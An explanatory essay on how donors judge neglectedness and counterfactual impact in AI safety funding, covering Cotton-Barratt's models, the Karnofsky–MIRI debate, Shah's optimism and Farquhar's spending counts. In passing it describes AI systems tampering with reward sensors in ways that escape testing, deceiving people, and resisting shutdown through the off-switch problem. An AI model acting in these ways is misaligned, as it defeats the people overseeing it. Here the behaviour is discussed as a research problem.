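# Neglectedness and counterfactual impact in AI safety funding: when would academia and industry do the research anyway?

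## What do neglectedness and counterfactual impact mean for a research grant?

AI safety research aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm through accident, misuse or loss of control. One of its standard problems comes from reinforcement learning, which trains a system to do whatever earns it the most reward. Holden Karnofsky's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) explains that a capable enough system might get the highest reward by tampering with the sensor that measures its reward. Engineers might see no sign of this in tests, because the tampering works only once the system has wide access to the real world. Finding a training method without that flaw is safety research. Research that aims to make AI systems able to do more is called capabilities research.

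Four kinds of funder support safety work. Companies that build AI employ their own research teams. Universities pay professors and train doctoral students, though much of their project money comes from outside. Governments give research grants and run institutes. The fourth kind is donors, meaning individuals and foundations. One donor, Coefficient Giving, is relevant here for both its ideas and its money. It began as GiveWell Labs, a project of the charity evaluator GiveWell, which Karnofsky co-founded, and later operated as Open Philanthropy. A donor has to consider the other funders because one of them may be about to fund the same project.

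A field's neglectedness is how few resources it receives, now or by the time a solution is needed, relative to what it could use. A grant's counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens with the grant and what would have happened without it. People often conflate the two. Donny Feng, writing on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, separates them by giving two reasons a donor might prefer a neglected field: the easy discoveries are still there to make, or nobody else is going to make them.

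A grant for a neglected problem can have little counterfactual impact. Suppose six people in the world study a certain fault in AI models, and every large AI company plans to put fifty engineers on it next year because customers have started to complain. The problem is badly neglected by headcount, but a grant for a seventh researcher would change very little, since the engineers would probably find whatever she finds some months later. A grant can also have a large impact in a crowded field, which may contain one good project that no company, agency or university will take on, so Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* allows for grants in crowded areas where the stakes are high enough.

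*Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014) points out that if a funder declines to pay for a piece of research, the research generally still happens, only later. If a field is spending R dollars a year when the solution arrives, one extra dollar today brings the solution forward by 1/R of a year. A $1m grant to a field that will be spending $10m a year therefore brings the solution forward by a tenth of a year, or about five weeks. The grant's counterfactual impact is the value of having the solution those five weeks sooner.

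### Three ratios

The usual tool for comparing fields is the importance, tractability and neglectedness framework. Karnofsky (2013), in *Refining the Goals of GiveWell Labs*, said that his team was looking for causes where philanthropic funding was low relative to the importance and tractability of the problem. A year later, in *Narrowing down U.S. Policy Areas*, he listed importance, tractability and "crowdedness", and admitted that crowdedness covered several different questions, such as how much attention an issue gets and how much of its funding comes from philanthropy. According to the EA Forum's *ITN framework* entry, Cotton-Barratt worked out the quantitative version in late 2014. The careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours then adopted it, and its *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* is still the fullest guide to using it.

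In that version the good done by an extra dollar is a product of three ratios:

good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The first ratio is importance, the value of solving one per cent of the problem. The second is tractability, how much of the problem is solved when resources rise by one per cent. The third is neglectedness, the only one a donor can calculate from a field's budget. An extra $20,000 is a one per cent increase for a field with $2m, while a field with $200m would need $2m for the same increase.

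Multiply the three and the middle terms cancel, leaving good done per dollar. Cotton-Barratt (2016), in a talk called "Prospecting for Gold", cheerfully called this step mathematically trivial. It holds for any problem whatever, and its merit is that people find the pieces easier to estimate than the whole. (He also preferred the word "uncrowdedness", because some people say "neglected" when they mean that a problem deserves more money.)

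For example, Coefficient Giving notes that cancer kills roughly eight times as many people as tuberculosis but gets about a hundred times as much research money (over $80 billion a year, against $800 million). An extra dollar therefore increases tuberculosis research funding by a percentage about a hundred times larger than it would for cancer. If deaths measure importance, and if 1% more money would solve the same share of either problem, then a dollar for tuberculosis research does about twelve times as much good as a dollar for cancer research (100 ÷ 8).

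### Why the first dollars count for more

The conclusion of that example depends heavily on the second "if". The three ratios don't guarantee that a dollar does more in a small field, because tractability could change as a field grows. People normally also assume logarithmic returns, meaning that every doubling of resources solves the same amount of the problem, whether the field goes from $1m to $2m or from $100m to $200m.

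Write S for the share of the problem solved, R for the resources in the field, and k for a constant that measures tractability. Then

S = k × ln(R) + a constant

and the progress from one more dollar is the slope of that curve,

dS/dR = k/R.

If solving the whole problem is worth B, an extra dollar is worth kB/R, where B is importance, k is tractability, and R is the resources already devoted to the problem. Neglectedness is 1/R.

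One reason to expect logarithmic returns is that donors may not know how hard a problem is. Suppose a donor thinks a problem is about equally likely to take $1m, $10m, $100m or $1 billion to solve. Raising total spending from $1m to $10m then buys about the same chance of success as raising it from $10m to $100m, at a tenth of the cost. The other reason applies to fields with many separate problems, where researchers tend to solve the easy ones first. Cotton-Barratt gave some evidence for this in an essay on what he named the "law of logarithmic returns". The philosopher Nicholas Rescher had argued in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries arrive at a steady rate while the resources going into science grow exponentially, which is what logarithmic returns would produce. Approvals of new drugs in the United States seem to follow a similar pattern.

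In AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), Sebastian Farquhar estimated that organisations working explicitly on extreme risks from AI spent $1.75m in 2014 and $6.56m in 2016. An extra $10,000 would have enlarged the field by 0.57 per cent in 2014 and by 0.15 per cent in 2016. By the formula, the marginal dollar was therefore about 3.7 times less valuable in 2016. A donor would have needed about $37,000 that year to achieve what $10,000 did in 2014.

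That answer holds importance and tractability fixed. It also measures a field's size by a year's spending, whereas the simplest form of Cotton-Barratt's model uses all the money spent to date, but the two stay in proportion as long as spending grows at a steady rate. A bigger concern is that the logarithmic curve fits worst at the very start of a field. Cotton-Barratt cited work by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who counted first-rate contributors to various sciences and found a logarithmic pattern in mature fields but a square-root pattern in young ones. AI safety was very young in 2014. Under a square-root curve, the value of a dollar falls with the square root of the field's size, so the drop between 2014 and 2016 is a factor of 1.9 instead of 3.7. The 3.7 is therefore a rough figure, even setting aside more general doubts about neglectedness as a guide.

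### Spending today and spending by the deadline

Cotton-Barratt used nuclear fusion as an example. He supposed that the world spends $5 billion a year on it, that success would be worth $1,000 billion a year, and that there is an even chance of success by the time total spending reaches a hundred times its present level. On these assumptions, an extra dollar brings about $22 of benefit by making cheap energy available sooner.

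A method for keeping a powerful AI system under control has a different kind of value, because it has to exist before somebody builds a system that needs it. If researchers find it three years ahead instead of two, the extra year may be worth little, but if they find it a year too late, the damage may be permanent. The value of the work therefore depends on how much everyone has done by the deadline. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) builds this into the formula by making the extra chance of success from one more unit of work proportional to 1/x, where x is the total that all payers will have put in before the solution is needed.

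People use "neglectedness" for two quantities. Present neglectedness, which the EA Forum's definition and most quick comparisons use, depends on what a field gets today. Eventual neglectedness depends on x.

The early donor's advantage in the 3.7 figure disappears if the field of AI safety goes on to spend $1 billion in total before the deadline and one donor's gift has no effect on what others give. A dollar given in 2014 and a dollar given in 2016 then each add one dollar to the same billion, so they are worth the same. In that case, the small size of the field in 2014 isn't a reason to give early. There may be other good reasons, for instance that later researchers can build on early results.

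Which of two fields looks like the better place to give can depend on whether we compare their spending this year or their total spending up to a deadline. Suppose field A spends $1.75m this year but grows, so that it will have spent $1 billion by its deadline in twenty years. Field B spends $6.56m every year, for a total of $131m over the same period. A dollar does 3.7 times more in A if we compare this year's budgets, but 7.6 times more in B if we compare the totals.

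Nobody knows x, because it lies in the future, and nobody knows the deadline either. Cotton-Barratt's paper compared work aimed at a world where human-level AI comes within twenty years with work aimed at a world where it comes in the five decades after that. The median guess among colleagues he asked was that the early case was only about a fifth as likely as the late one, but that the late case would receive ten times as much work in total. Combining these guesses with an allowance for how much easier it is to foresee near-term needs made extra work on the early case about three times as valuable. That result is uncertain, since guesses for the tenfold ratio ran from 1.4 to 30. Whatever the numbers, the less time remains, the less others can add to the total, and the closer the two measures of neglectedness come to each other.

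80,000 Hours concedes that it has no general way to handle problems that will attract far more effort later, and suggests that people consider where resources are heading as well as where they are now. Karnofsky faced the same difficulty in 2016. He judged AI risk highly neglected at the time, but one of his reservations was that AI companies and academics might "end up pursuing essentially all relevant angles" and make his grants superfluous.

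### When other funders react

All of this assumes that other funders won't change their plans in response to a grant, which Cotton-Barratt called "unresponsive funding". He used this assumption because he believed it was roughly correct, but he noted that extra money might attract more funding to a field in the medium term and displace some in the long term.

One way a grant can fail is through displacement, which economists call "crowding out". The grant pays for work that someone else would have paid for, which frees their money for other uses. For example, a company sets aside $1m to build tests that show whether its models deceive users. A foundation then gives a university $1m to build the same tests and publish them. The company uses the published tests and moves its own $1m to a new product. The foundation has in effect paid for that product, and the world has the same amount of safety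 research as it would have had without the grant.

How bad this is depends on where the freed money goes. If the company had moved its $1m to another safety problem, the foundation would have lost almost nothing. Cotton-Barratt multiplied freed money by a factor V, the value of a dollar in the other party's hands compared with one's own. He suggested 0.8 for people who fund malaria vaccines, since their next project would probably be nearly as good. A donor who worries about AI and expects a company to spend the money on capabilities research might reasonably set V at zero or below.

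The reverse case is crowding in, where a grant causes others to spend more on the same subject. Suppose a donor spends $50,000 on a workshop that introduces computer scientists to a safety problem, and two of them go on to win $400,000 of government money for projects they would not otherwise have proposed. The donor's $50,000 has then led to $450,000 of work in total. When Coefficient Giving commits to a field for several years, it hopes that other funders will take the field more seriously and spend more on it.

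Crowding in also changes which measure of the field's size to divide by. In a second model, Cotton-Barratt assumed that growth compounds, so that a donor who raises the total work done so far by one per cent also raises the total at every later date by one per cent. Suppose a field has spent $5m to date and will have spent $1 billion by the deadline, 200 times as much. Under this assumption, a dollar today leads to $200 of work by then. Its value is proportional to 200 ÷ $1 billion, or 1 ÷ $5m, so it again depends on the field's present size. With his colleagues' median guesses, this model reversed the earlier result, and work on the late case came out about one and a half times as valuable as work on the early one.

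Cotton-Barratt built the two models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them. Their estimates differ by a factor of 200 in the example just given, so a donor who wants to know how much a donation would achieve has to find out how other funders would respond to it.

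## What is the argument that donors should fund only what others will not?

Some people think they already know how other funders will react to the risks from AI. They expect companies and universities to pay for safety research themselves once they need it. The argument for leaving the work to them goes like this:

1. The problem will become visible while there is still time to deal with it, because AI systems will fail in small ways before any of them fails catastrophically.
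2. Companies and academics will then have the motive, the skill and the money to work on it.
3. Their work will be good enough, and they will finish it in time.
4. A grant for the same work therefore changes little, and the donor should pay for something else.

The conclusion depends on all three forecasts coming true. Someone who gives each a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should be only about 73% confident that others will deliver the research (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

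The conclusion has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, a grant for work that others will do is worthless, so the donor should rule it out. In the weak form, the donor discounts the grant by the chance that others would have done the work, and may still make it. *When is AI safety research harmful*, a post on the EA Forum, gives an example of the weak form when it says that highly theoretical safety research plausibly won't happen anyway, and so adds to the total amount of safety research, while empirical research has a smaller counterfactual impact. Most of the disagreement since 2013 has been about the size of the discount.

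### Waiting for a watershed

An early version of the argument came up in October 2013, when Karnofsky met staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit in Berkeley that studied the theory of safe AI. Two scientific advisers joined him. Jacob Steinhardt was a doctoral student in computer science at the time, and Dario Amodei was a biophysicist who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic.

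Open Philanthropy's edited transcript *A conversation about MIRI strategy* begins with MIRI's reasons for doing the work itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, its best-known researcher, thought civilization wasn't handling the problem on its own and didn't expect that to change. Luke Muehlhauser, its executive director, wanted to start making technical progress "since no one else will".

Yudkowsky also described the opposing theory, that nobody takes the problem seriously now but everyone will after a "watershed moment" when people agree that AI is imminent. Amodei answered that he had offered that theory himself. Karnofsky thought it might be true, but he also thought MIRI could get academics interested before then by raising the profile of the issue in the right community.

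MIRI's evidence was that hardly anyone was working on the problem and that those who tried had little intelligent to say. Karnofsky accepted the observation but not the forecast. He pointed out that people who engage casually with a subject often say stupid things until the field gains some credibility, and then get much smarter about it. In his view, academics were brilliant once they had picked a problem, but they picked somewhat randomly. All they lacked was "cause neutrality", the habit of choosing a problem because it matters. If he was right, the skill already existed, and a donor could do a lot of good just by giving academics a reason to look at this problem.

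The two sides also disagreed about how people respond to warnings. According to MIRI's (2014) summary of the disagreements, Karnofsky and Amodei thought it relatively easy to rally people behind safety, and Yudkowsky thought it hard. In the transcript, Amodei cited NASA, which takes asteroids seriously although the yearly odds of a disaster are tiny, and DARPA, the US military's research agency, which he believed had once declined to fund synthetic biology over safety concerns. Yudkowsky replied that some dangers are much easier to understand than others. He thought governments could grasp asteroids, global warming and, up to a point, engineered viruses, but not AI. The asteroid example also seems weak to me because nobody earns money from asteroids, whereas a company that finds a flaw in its best-selling model has a motive to hope the flaw is minor.

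Karnofsky also favored waiting because he expected that the hardest problems, if they turned out to matter at all, would be easier to solve later with help from more advanced AI. On this view, the "others" who will do the work include AI systems. Yudkowsky answered that there might be no time left to use such tools once they existed, and that tools good enough to help might not be safe. He couldn't picture a world in which everyone knew how to build a safe AI but nobody had known how to build an unsafe one five years before.

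In the same year, Muehlhauser asked the broader question of whether the world's elites would navigate the creation of AI "just fine". In *Elites and AI* he answered "probably not", though he thought the question deserved more investigation. Optimists expect warning signs to come first and leaders to act on them, since a catastrophe would hit leaders too. But leaders have also ignored clear warnings, and AI might arrive without any.

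### How MIRI picked its problems

MIRI chose its research topics partly by whether others would work on them. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) limited MIRI's agenda to problems that researchers could make progress on immediately, that were "uncrowded", that bore on safety in particular, and that nobody could safely delegate to an AI system. A problem was uncrowded if it wasn't already getting an abundance of research and if "normal" AI research might not solve it. This definition combined the current level of research with a forecast. A year later, MIRI gave only the forecast, calling problems uncrowded if they were "not likely to be addressed during normal capabilities research".

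One problem that met the test was how to give an AI system preferences that lead it to shut down when somebody presses a button, without also giving it a reason to press the button itself or to stop people from pressing it. Soares and Fallenstein feared that the theory behind such problems "might not be developed by default", because engineers might build a smarter-than-human system using methods they didn't fully understand. They conceded that theory has often come before application without any special effort, but argued that it doesn't always, and that a field where mistakes could be catastrophic shouldn't count on that.

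Soares and Fallenstein called program verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification, "absolutely crucial" for extremely reliable programs. They left it out anyway, primarily because "a vibrant community" was already studying it. This was a reasonable way for MIRI, whose research team had only three people in 2015, to narrow a very long list. A foundation with millions to spend has more to lose by applying the same rule, since it might pass over something crucial that the existing community would finish late or not at all.

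### Redundant or inefficient

Karnofsky's organisation, then called Open Philanthropy, set out the argument in a 2015 "shallow investigation", its term for a brief first look at a field. Its team judged that the largest risks from AI were probably at least a couple of decades away. Whatever donors did in the meantime, others might do the most important work once the risks became "more imminent and comprehensible", making early efforts "redundant or comparably inefficient". Redundant efforts would achieve nothing, as the strong form of the argument claims, while inefficient ones would achieve something, but less than the same money would have achieved later or elsewhere.

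The team still saw a case for starting early. In a survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, many AI researchers gave a 10% chance that machines would be able to do most human professions within ten years. The world might also need a mature safety field years before advanced AI arrived, and such a field takes a long time to grow. Even if AI was decades off, early donors might shape the field in ways that mattered later.

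Another of the team's reasons was that much of the research overlapped with nearer problems, such as surveillance, autonomous weapons and unemployment, so it might do some good even if it had no effect on the distant ones. But this overlap is also a reason for donors not to fund the research, because others are most likely to pay for work that helps with today's problems.

There was already some evidence about whether academics would take up the subject. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit distributing $10m from Elon Musk, had received about 300 applications asking for nearly $100m in total. Many researchers were therefore willing to do work they could describe as safety research, but the applications don't show how many would have done similar work without a grant.

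Karnofsky had a second worry in 2015, which he recounted in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016). The positive attention to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, followed by an open letter from researchers and Musk's gift, had helped persuade him that the risk was real. But it might have persuaded other people too, so that "the cause was no longer promising just as I saw the case for it". Any donor who relies on public evidence has this problem. Karnofsky dealt with it by looking at who was in the field, and he hired the researcher Daniel Dewey to survey it.

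In May 2016, Karnofsky announced that AI risk would be a major priority and wrote that the activities he was considering "wouldn't be redundant with those of other funders". His main reason was that he wanted leading AI researchers to take leading roles in thinking about the risks, but their fields, "culturally and institutionally", gave them little incentive to do so. According to his other account of that period, this was partly because the risks didn't correspond to any recognisable near-term problem or belong naturally to any branch of computer science, and some researchers were reluctant to discuss them for fear of appearing unserious.

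He had also looked at the other possible funders. Some private AI labs had expressed informal interest. Government funders appeared heavily constrained, and Musk had turned his attention to OpenAI, then a non-profit. Karnofsky knew of no other private funder on a similar scale. He and his colleagues also talked to 25 AI researchers, making a particular effort to find sceptics. Most seemed to support his plans, and most had spent little time on the subject.

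All of this is good evidence about 2016, but the argument for waiting is about what happens later. Karnofsky accepted much of that argument, predicting in the same post that when transformative AI was very close, many people would be "intensely aware" of the risks and would work to reduce them. He wanted to start anyway because he saw at least a 10% chance of such AI arriving within 20 years, and because philanthropy seemed well suited to the slow work of building a field. Given his reservation about companies and academics, he clearly saw some chance of redundancy too.

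Amodei answered this argument himself when he was a researcher at OpenAI. In *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), the blogger Jeff Kaufman asked him why anyone needed to do AI safety research for altruistic reasons when industry also wants AI systems that do what people want. Amodei replied that safety and transparency research is difficult and has more long-term than short-term benefit, so it will tend to get too little investment. He added that there were many more promising research directions than researchers, so what got explored depended heavily on what researchers found interesting.

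His first point gives reason to expect too little investment from companies, but not to expect none, so it supports only a discount. His point about researchers may be more useful to a donor. If people are scarcer than ideas, a grant that gets good researchers interested in a neglected question can change what the field discovers, even if it adds little to the field's total budget.

### Safe by default

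In an August 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, gave the fullest defence of the idea that others will solve the problem. His "extremely rough" guess, recorded in *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, was a 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even without further intervention from "longtermists". Longtermists give great weight to the far future, which is why many of them work on AI safety. Asya Bergal, one of the interviewers, called the figure "unusually large" in *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism* (2019).

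Shah's argument assumes that AI systems will improve gradually, so they will fail in ways that fall short of extinction before they fail in ways that cause it. He thought that a catastrophe would almost certainly involve an AI system deceiving people, and he would be very surprised if no earlier, weaker system had been caught trying to do so. He expected researchers to then investigate and fix the underlying fault, since extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else. Shah later summarized the argument as the claim that people will see problems in advance and solve them, because "nobody wants to build unaligned AI".

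Shah cited fairness as a precedent. Once somebody noticed that AI systems weren't particularly fair, a great deal of research on fairness followed. Companies kept deploying the systems in the meantime, which Shah thought was right because the benefits outweighed the harm. The example supports his view that researchers respond to visible failures, but it is much weaker evidence that they finish in time. Fairness research had no deadline because companies could keep using flawed systems while it went on, and they couldn't safely do that with a system capable of causing a catastrophe.

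Shah's 90% applies to a world in which the AI safety field vanishes but its existing work remains, along with conscientious AI researchers. It isn't a forecast for a world in which no donor ever paid for safety research, and earlier grants may deserve some credit for the figure. The 90% also includes both cases where researchers find and repair a dangerous fault and cases where the fault never appears. Shah took the second possibility seriously because he doubted that future AI systems would fit the standard arguments for risk. The interview left out other dangers, such as misuse.

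The estimate also depends on progress being gradual. If AI went from below human level to far above it within a week, Shah put the chance of doom at about 70%, "maybe more", though he trusted that number even less. He said historical case studies of new technologies, or studies of how AI researchers deal with problems, could change his mind about whether the field would handle problems by default.

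Shah, now head of AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind, told Wiblin of 80,000 Hours in an interview this year that he still saw "no particularly compelling argument" that AI systems will by default end up with goals catastrophically different from humanity's. He has worked on safety since 2017, so he clearly doesn't think a high chance of success by default makes further work worthless.

### Putting numbers on the discount

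A simple model makes it easier to compare the two forms:

value of a grant = (1 − p)·V + p·E + D

Here p is the chance that others deliver the same result in time, and V is the value of having the result at all. (In the previous section, V stood for the value of freed money in another funder's hands.) E is the value of having the result earlier than others would have produced it, which Bostrom regards as the real value of a discovery. D is the effect of any resources the grant frees for other uses. For now, we assume that the grantee will succeed.

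Let V be 100, E be 10 and D be zero. If there is an 80% chance that others would deliver, the grant is worth

0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 10 = 28.

If the chance is 95%, it is worth

0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 10 = 14.5.

The same grant would be worth 100 if there were no chance of anyone else delivering the result, so the discount is steep. The grant is still worth 10 if others are certain to deliver, because the world gets the result sooner. Once p passes about 0.91, most of the grant's value comes from getting the result sooner.

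The strong form is right only if p is exactly 1 and E and D are zero or cancel out. A p of 1 means being certain that the problem will become apparent, that others will work on it, and that they will succeed before the deadline. None of the people quoted above was that certain.

Displacement can matter more than the discount. If a company spends the money it saves on capabilities research that does 20 units of harm, D is −20, and the grant's value falls from 14.5 to −5.5.

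Real grantees often fail, and the reason why others might fail then becomes important. Keep p at 0.8 and D at zero, and suppose the grantee has an even chance of success whatever the others do. The grant is worth half of 28, or 14. Now suppose that others fail mainly when the problem is very hard, and that in those cases the grantee has only a 10% chance:

0.2 × 0.1 × 100 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 10 = 6.

A donor achieves more by funding work that is neglected because nobody has a reason to do it than work that is neglected because nobody knows how. The reasons Karnofsky gave for the neglect in 2016 were mostly about incentives, which is the more hopeful case for a donor.

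The weak form still holds, but it doesn't support a rule of funding *only* what others will not. For example, if grantees are again sure to succeed and E and D are zero, a donor might compare two grants of the same size. One pays for work that others have a 90% chance of delivering, on a problem worth 1,000. The other pays for work that others have a 10% chance of delivering, on a problem worth 100.

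0.1 × 1,000 = 100

0.9 × 100 = 90

The grant for the crowded problem is better, and a donor who ruled out everything others would probably do would miss it. Program verification might have been such a case for a larger funder than MIRI.

But if the chance that others will do the work on the big problem is 91% instead of 90%, the two grants tie, and at 95% the first is worth only 50. The same five-point error on the smaller problem, from 10% to 15%, lowers that grant's value only from 90 to 85. Shah's first answer, before he settled on 90%, was "80 to 90%", and in this model a grant is worth twice as much at 80% as at 90%. A donor who backs work that others will probably do therefore needs a much more exact forecast of their behaviour than one who backs work that others will probably leave alone.

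## How much safety research were companies and universities doing by the mid-2010s?

In 2015 Karnofsky's team looked for organisations working on the risks from advanced AI and listed five, none of them companies. MIRI had raised $1,237,557 in 2014. The Future of Humanity Institute, Nick Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, had a budget of about $1m in 2013. The other three were too new to have figures: the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, the Future of Life Institute in Boston, and the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) at Stanford. The team also noticed that very little of the work came from people with much expertise in machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data.

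### Counting researchers

Farquhar's spending figures come from a more detailed count, which AI Impacts republished in February 2017. He included organisations that described themselves as working to reduce extreme risks from superintelligent machines, along with those that others in the field pointed out to him. If an organisation also did other work, he estimated the share of its spending that went to safety. He tried to count money when it was spent, regardless of when the donor announced it. For 2014 he put MIRI at $0.95m and the Future of Humanity Institute at $0.80m. Both figures are lower than those Karnofsky's team collected, which were MIRI's income and the Future of Humanity Institute's whole budget, including its work on other dangers.

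His estimates, in millions of dollars, were:

| | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research in industry | 0 | 0.70 | 1.60 | 2.10 |
| Technical research at universities | 0 | 0 | 1.22 | 1.48 |
| Technical research at non-profits | 0.95 | 1.65 | 1.84 | 2.08 |
| All safety work, including strategy and outreach | 1.75 | 3.28 | 6.56 | 10.5 |

Farquhar called the 2017 data "a very loose guess". The total includes $1m that he assumed for the Center for Applied Rationality, a non-profit that teaches reasoning skills. It leaves out a research centre that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning, was about to open.

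Farquhar had no industry budgets to work from, so he asked some of the researchers, and some people outside the companies, roughly how much time each person spent on safety. He estimated that Google DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google had bought in 2014, had three to four full-time safety researchers at the end of 2016, and that OpenAI and Google Brain, Google's other AI research group, each had between half a researcher and one and a half. He then multiplied by $300,000 a year per researcher, to cover salary, overheads and computing, which gave $1m for DeepMind, $450,000 for OpenAI and $150,000 for Google Brain. The total of $1.6m is equivalent to 5.3 researchers in the whole of industry, fewer than the seven research fellows at MIRI.

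Even 5.3 is probably too high for 2016 as a whole, because most of DeepMind's safety researchers arrived right at the end of the year. If one worked there all year and three more joined for the last quarter, DeepMind got 1.75 years of safety work, worth about $525,000, or roughly half of what Farquhar entered. He also entered $150,000 for OpenAI in 2015, although its founders announced it only on 11 December of that year.

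The $300,000 cost per researcher is also a guess. If it were $600,000, industry's spending in 2016 would double to $3.2m, and its share of the field's total would rise from 24% to 39%. Headcount is the better guide because it doesn't depend on the assumed cost.

Spending figures also exaggerate how fast the field was growing. Several key researchers moved to DeepMind and OpenAI from universities and non-profits such as MIRI. Farquhar estimated that a researcher who left a lightly funded non-profit for OpenAI would cost about ten times as much after the move. Total spending would then rise even though the field had no more researchers than before.

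In his count, about four researchers at a single profit-making company did all the commercial safety research in 2016. DeepMind and Google Brain both belonged to that company, and OpenAI was a non-profit funded by donations. Research leaders at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft had signed an open letter in January 2015 that called for work on keeping AI robust and beneficial, but none of the three companies appears in the count.

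Farquhar's figures also have a large gap in the other direction, because they leave out research on verification, auditing, transparency and similar subjects by people who did it for reasons other than safety. He found it hard to judge how relevant this work was or to get budgets for it. His zeros for universities in 2014 and 2015 therefore mean that he found no university running a technical research programme explicitly aimed at safety, not that professors were doing nothing useful for it.

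### Three hundred applications

The universities' rise from nothing to $1.22m in 2016 came almost entirely from one round of grants. The Future of Life Institute ran it, mainly with money Elon Musk gave after the institute's conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015. According to CSER (2015), the Cambridge centre on Karnofsky's list, most of the money was for technical AI research and the rest for related work in fields such as economics, law and ethics. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said in an interview carried by Malay Mail (2015) that all investment until then had gone into making AI systems more intelligent.

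Tegmark (2015), in *AI grant results*, called the roughly 300 applications to the Future of Life Institute an overwhelming response and reported that the institute had invited about the strongest quarter to send full proposals. In July the institute chose 37 winners and planned to give them about $7m, including $1,186,000 from Open Philanthropy. Its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* later put the amount awarded at $6.5m. About one applicant in eight won a grant, and the grants came to about 7% of the nearly $100m that all applicants had requested.

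According to the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, the largest grant, $1.5m, went to Bostrom for an AI strategy centre that Oxford and Cambridge would run together. About $449,000 more went to conferences and training, which left about $5m for everything else. According to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015), the grant to Bostrom would make the Future of Humanity Institute the world's largest research institute working on responses to smarter-than-human AI. The field was so small that $1.5m, shared between two universities, was enough to do this.

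Much of the $5m paid for technical work. Thomas Dietterich, at Oregon State University, proposed algorithms that would detect situations their designers had not foreseen, and then act cautiously or ask a person for help. Owain Evans, at Oxford, wanted AI systems to learn what people value from their choices, without assuming that people always choose well. Someone who procrastinates, for example, doesn't necessarily value the delay. Paul Christiano, at Berkeley, planned to study systems that do what an absent human overseer would have told them to do. Other winners studied legal liability, the economic effects of AI and human control of weapons, so the round covered much more than extreme risks.

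Until then, academics willing to do safety research had few places to ask for money. Francesca Rossi, president of the main international conference on AI, said the programme "fills a gap" in international funding, according to the announcement, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015). Rossi was also one of the grant winners.

The unfunded $93m, though, overstates how much good safety research lacked funding. In *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), Open Philanthropy praises the overall quality of the applications, but its staff found significantly fewer very strong proposals in the first round than the institute's estimate had led them to expect. Open Philanthropy's $1,186,000, added to the $6m from Musk, let the institute fund every proposal that its review panel had rated among the strongest.

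Some strong proposals from leading institutions had dropped out between the rounds. The institute had told finalists that proposals under $100,000 were more likely to win, and several applicants told Open Philanthropy's staff that they were thinking of withdrawing. Open Philanthropy suspected that the small budgets were part of the reason for the dropouts, and that this helped explain why the winners included fairly little work on deep learning, the training of large neural networks behind most of the recent progress in AI. If so, the academics closest to the frontier were among the hardest to attract with small grants.

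The grants were small. When Open Philanthropy reviewed the projects a year and a half later, it was surprised that many of them had about $60,000 a year, less than it would expect one graduate student to cost. By then the institute was reporting 43 peer-reviewed papers from the programme. Open Philanthropy had also become more worried that some researchers were continuing their existing work and calling it safety research.

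Its staff picked out nine projects that looked promising and would probably not have happened without the call. They thought eight other grants had gone to people in the effective altruism community who would have been somewhat likely to do similar work anyway. They also thought at least some of six projects on policy and strategy would have gone ahead without the money. They had little confidence in these judgments because they hadn't studied the projects in depth.

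Relabelling also affects Farquhar's count. A professor who had spent ten years studying how AI systems explain their decisions would be counted only once she won one of these grants. Some of the growth at universities between 2015 and 2016 may therefore be a change in what people called their research. Donors paid for nearly all the academic research he counted, so the count is very little evidence of what universities would have done without them.

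### Pledges and payrolls

Companies made promises about safety before they hired anyone to work on it. Google set up an AI ethics board when it bought DeepMind in January 2014, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*. Such a board can restrain a company, but it doesn't research how to build safe systems. Farquhar recorded no industry spending on safety research that year.

In December 2015 Musk and other backers pledged $1 billion to OpenAI, but the money was for AI research in general, not safety research in particular. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) introduced OpenAI as a response to the dangers of superintelligent AI, on which there had been "little practical effort" so far. But Higginbotham (2015), in *Elon Musk, Amazon Create Artificial Intelligence Research Center*, described a plan to advance the technology and make the results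 public. The founding statement, which Conn (2015) reproduced in *OpenAI Announced*, treated safety as a limit on access to AI, which it said should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely".

The founders also said they expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of the $1 billion in the next few years, according to The Kurzweil Library's *Musk, others commit $1 billion to non-profit AI research company* (2015). A year later, by Farquhar's estimate, OpenAI was spending $450,000 a year on safety research, less than 0.05% of the pledge. Counting the $1 billion as safety funding in 2015 would have greatly overstated the field's resources.

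In September 2016 Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI and promised to carry out research and recommend good practice on subjects such as fairness, transparency and reliability. This was a sign that companies were taking safety more seriously, but Farquhar's count for that year includes no research spending by the partnership.

University announcements need to be read with the same care. AI100, which Stanford launched in autumn 2014, set out to study how AI would affect people's lives over a hundred years. The project is mainly a commitment to observe what AI does to society, and Farquhar entered nothing for it either.

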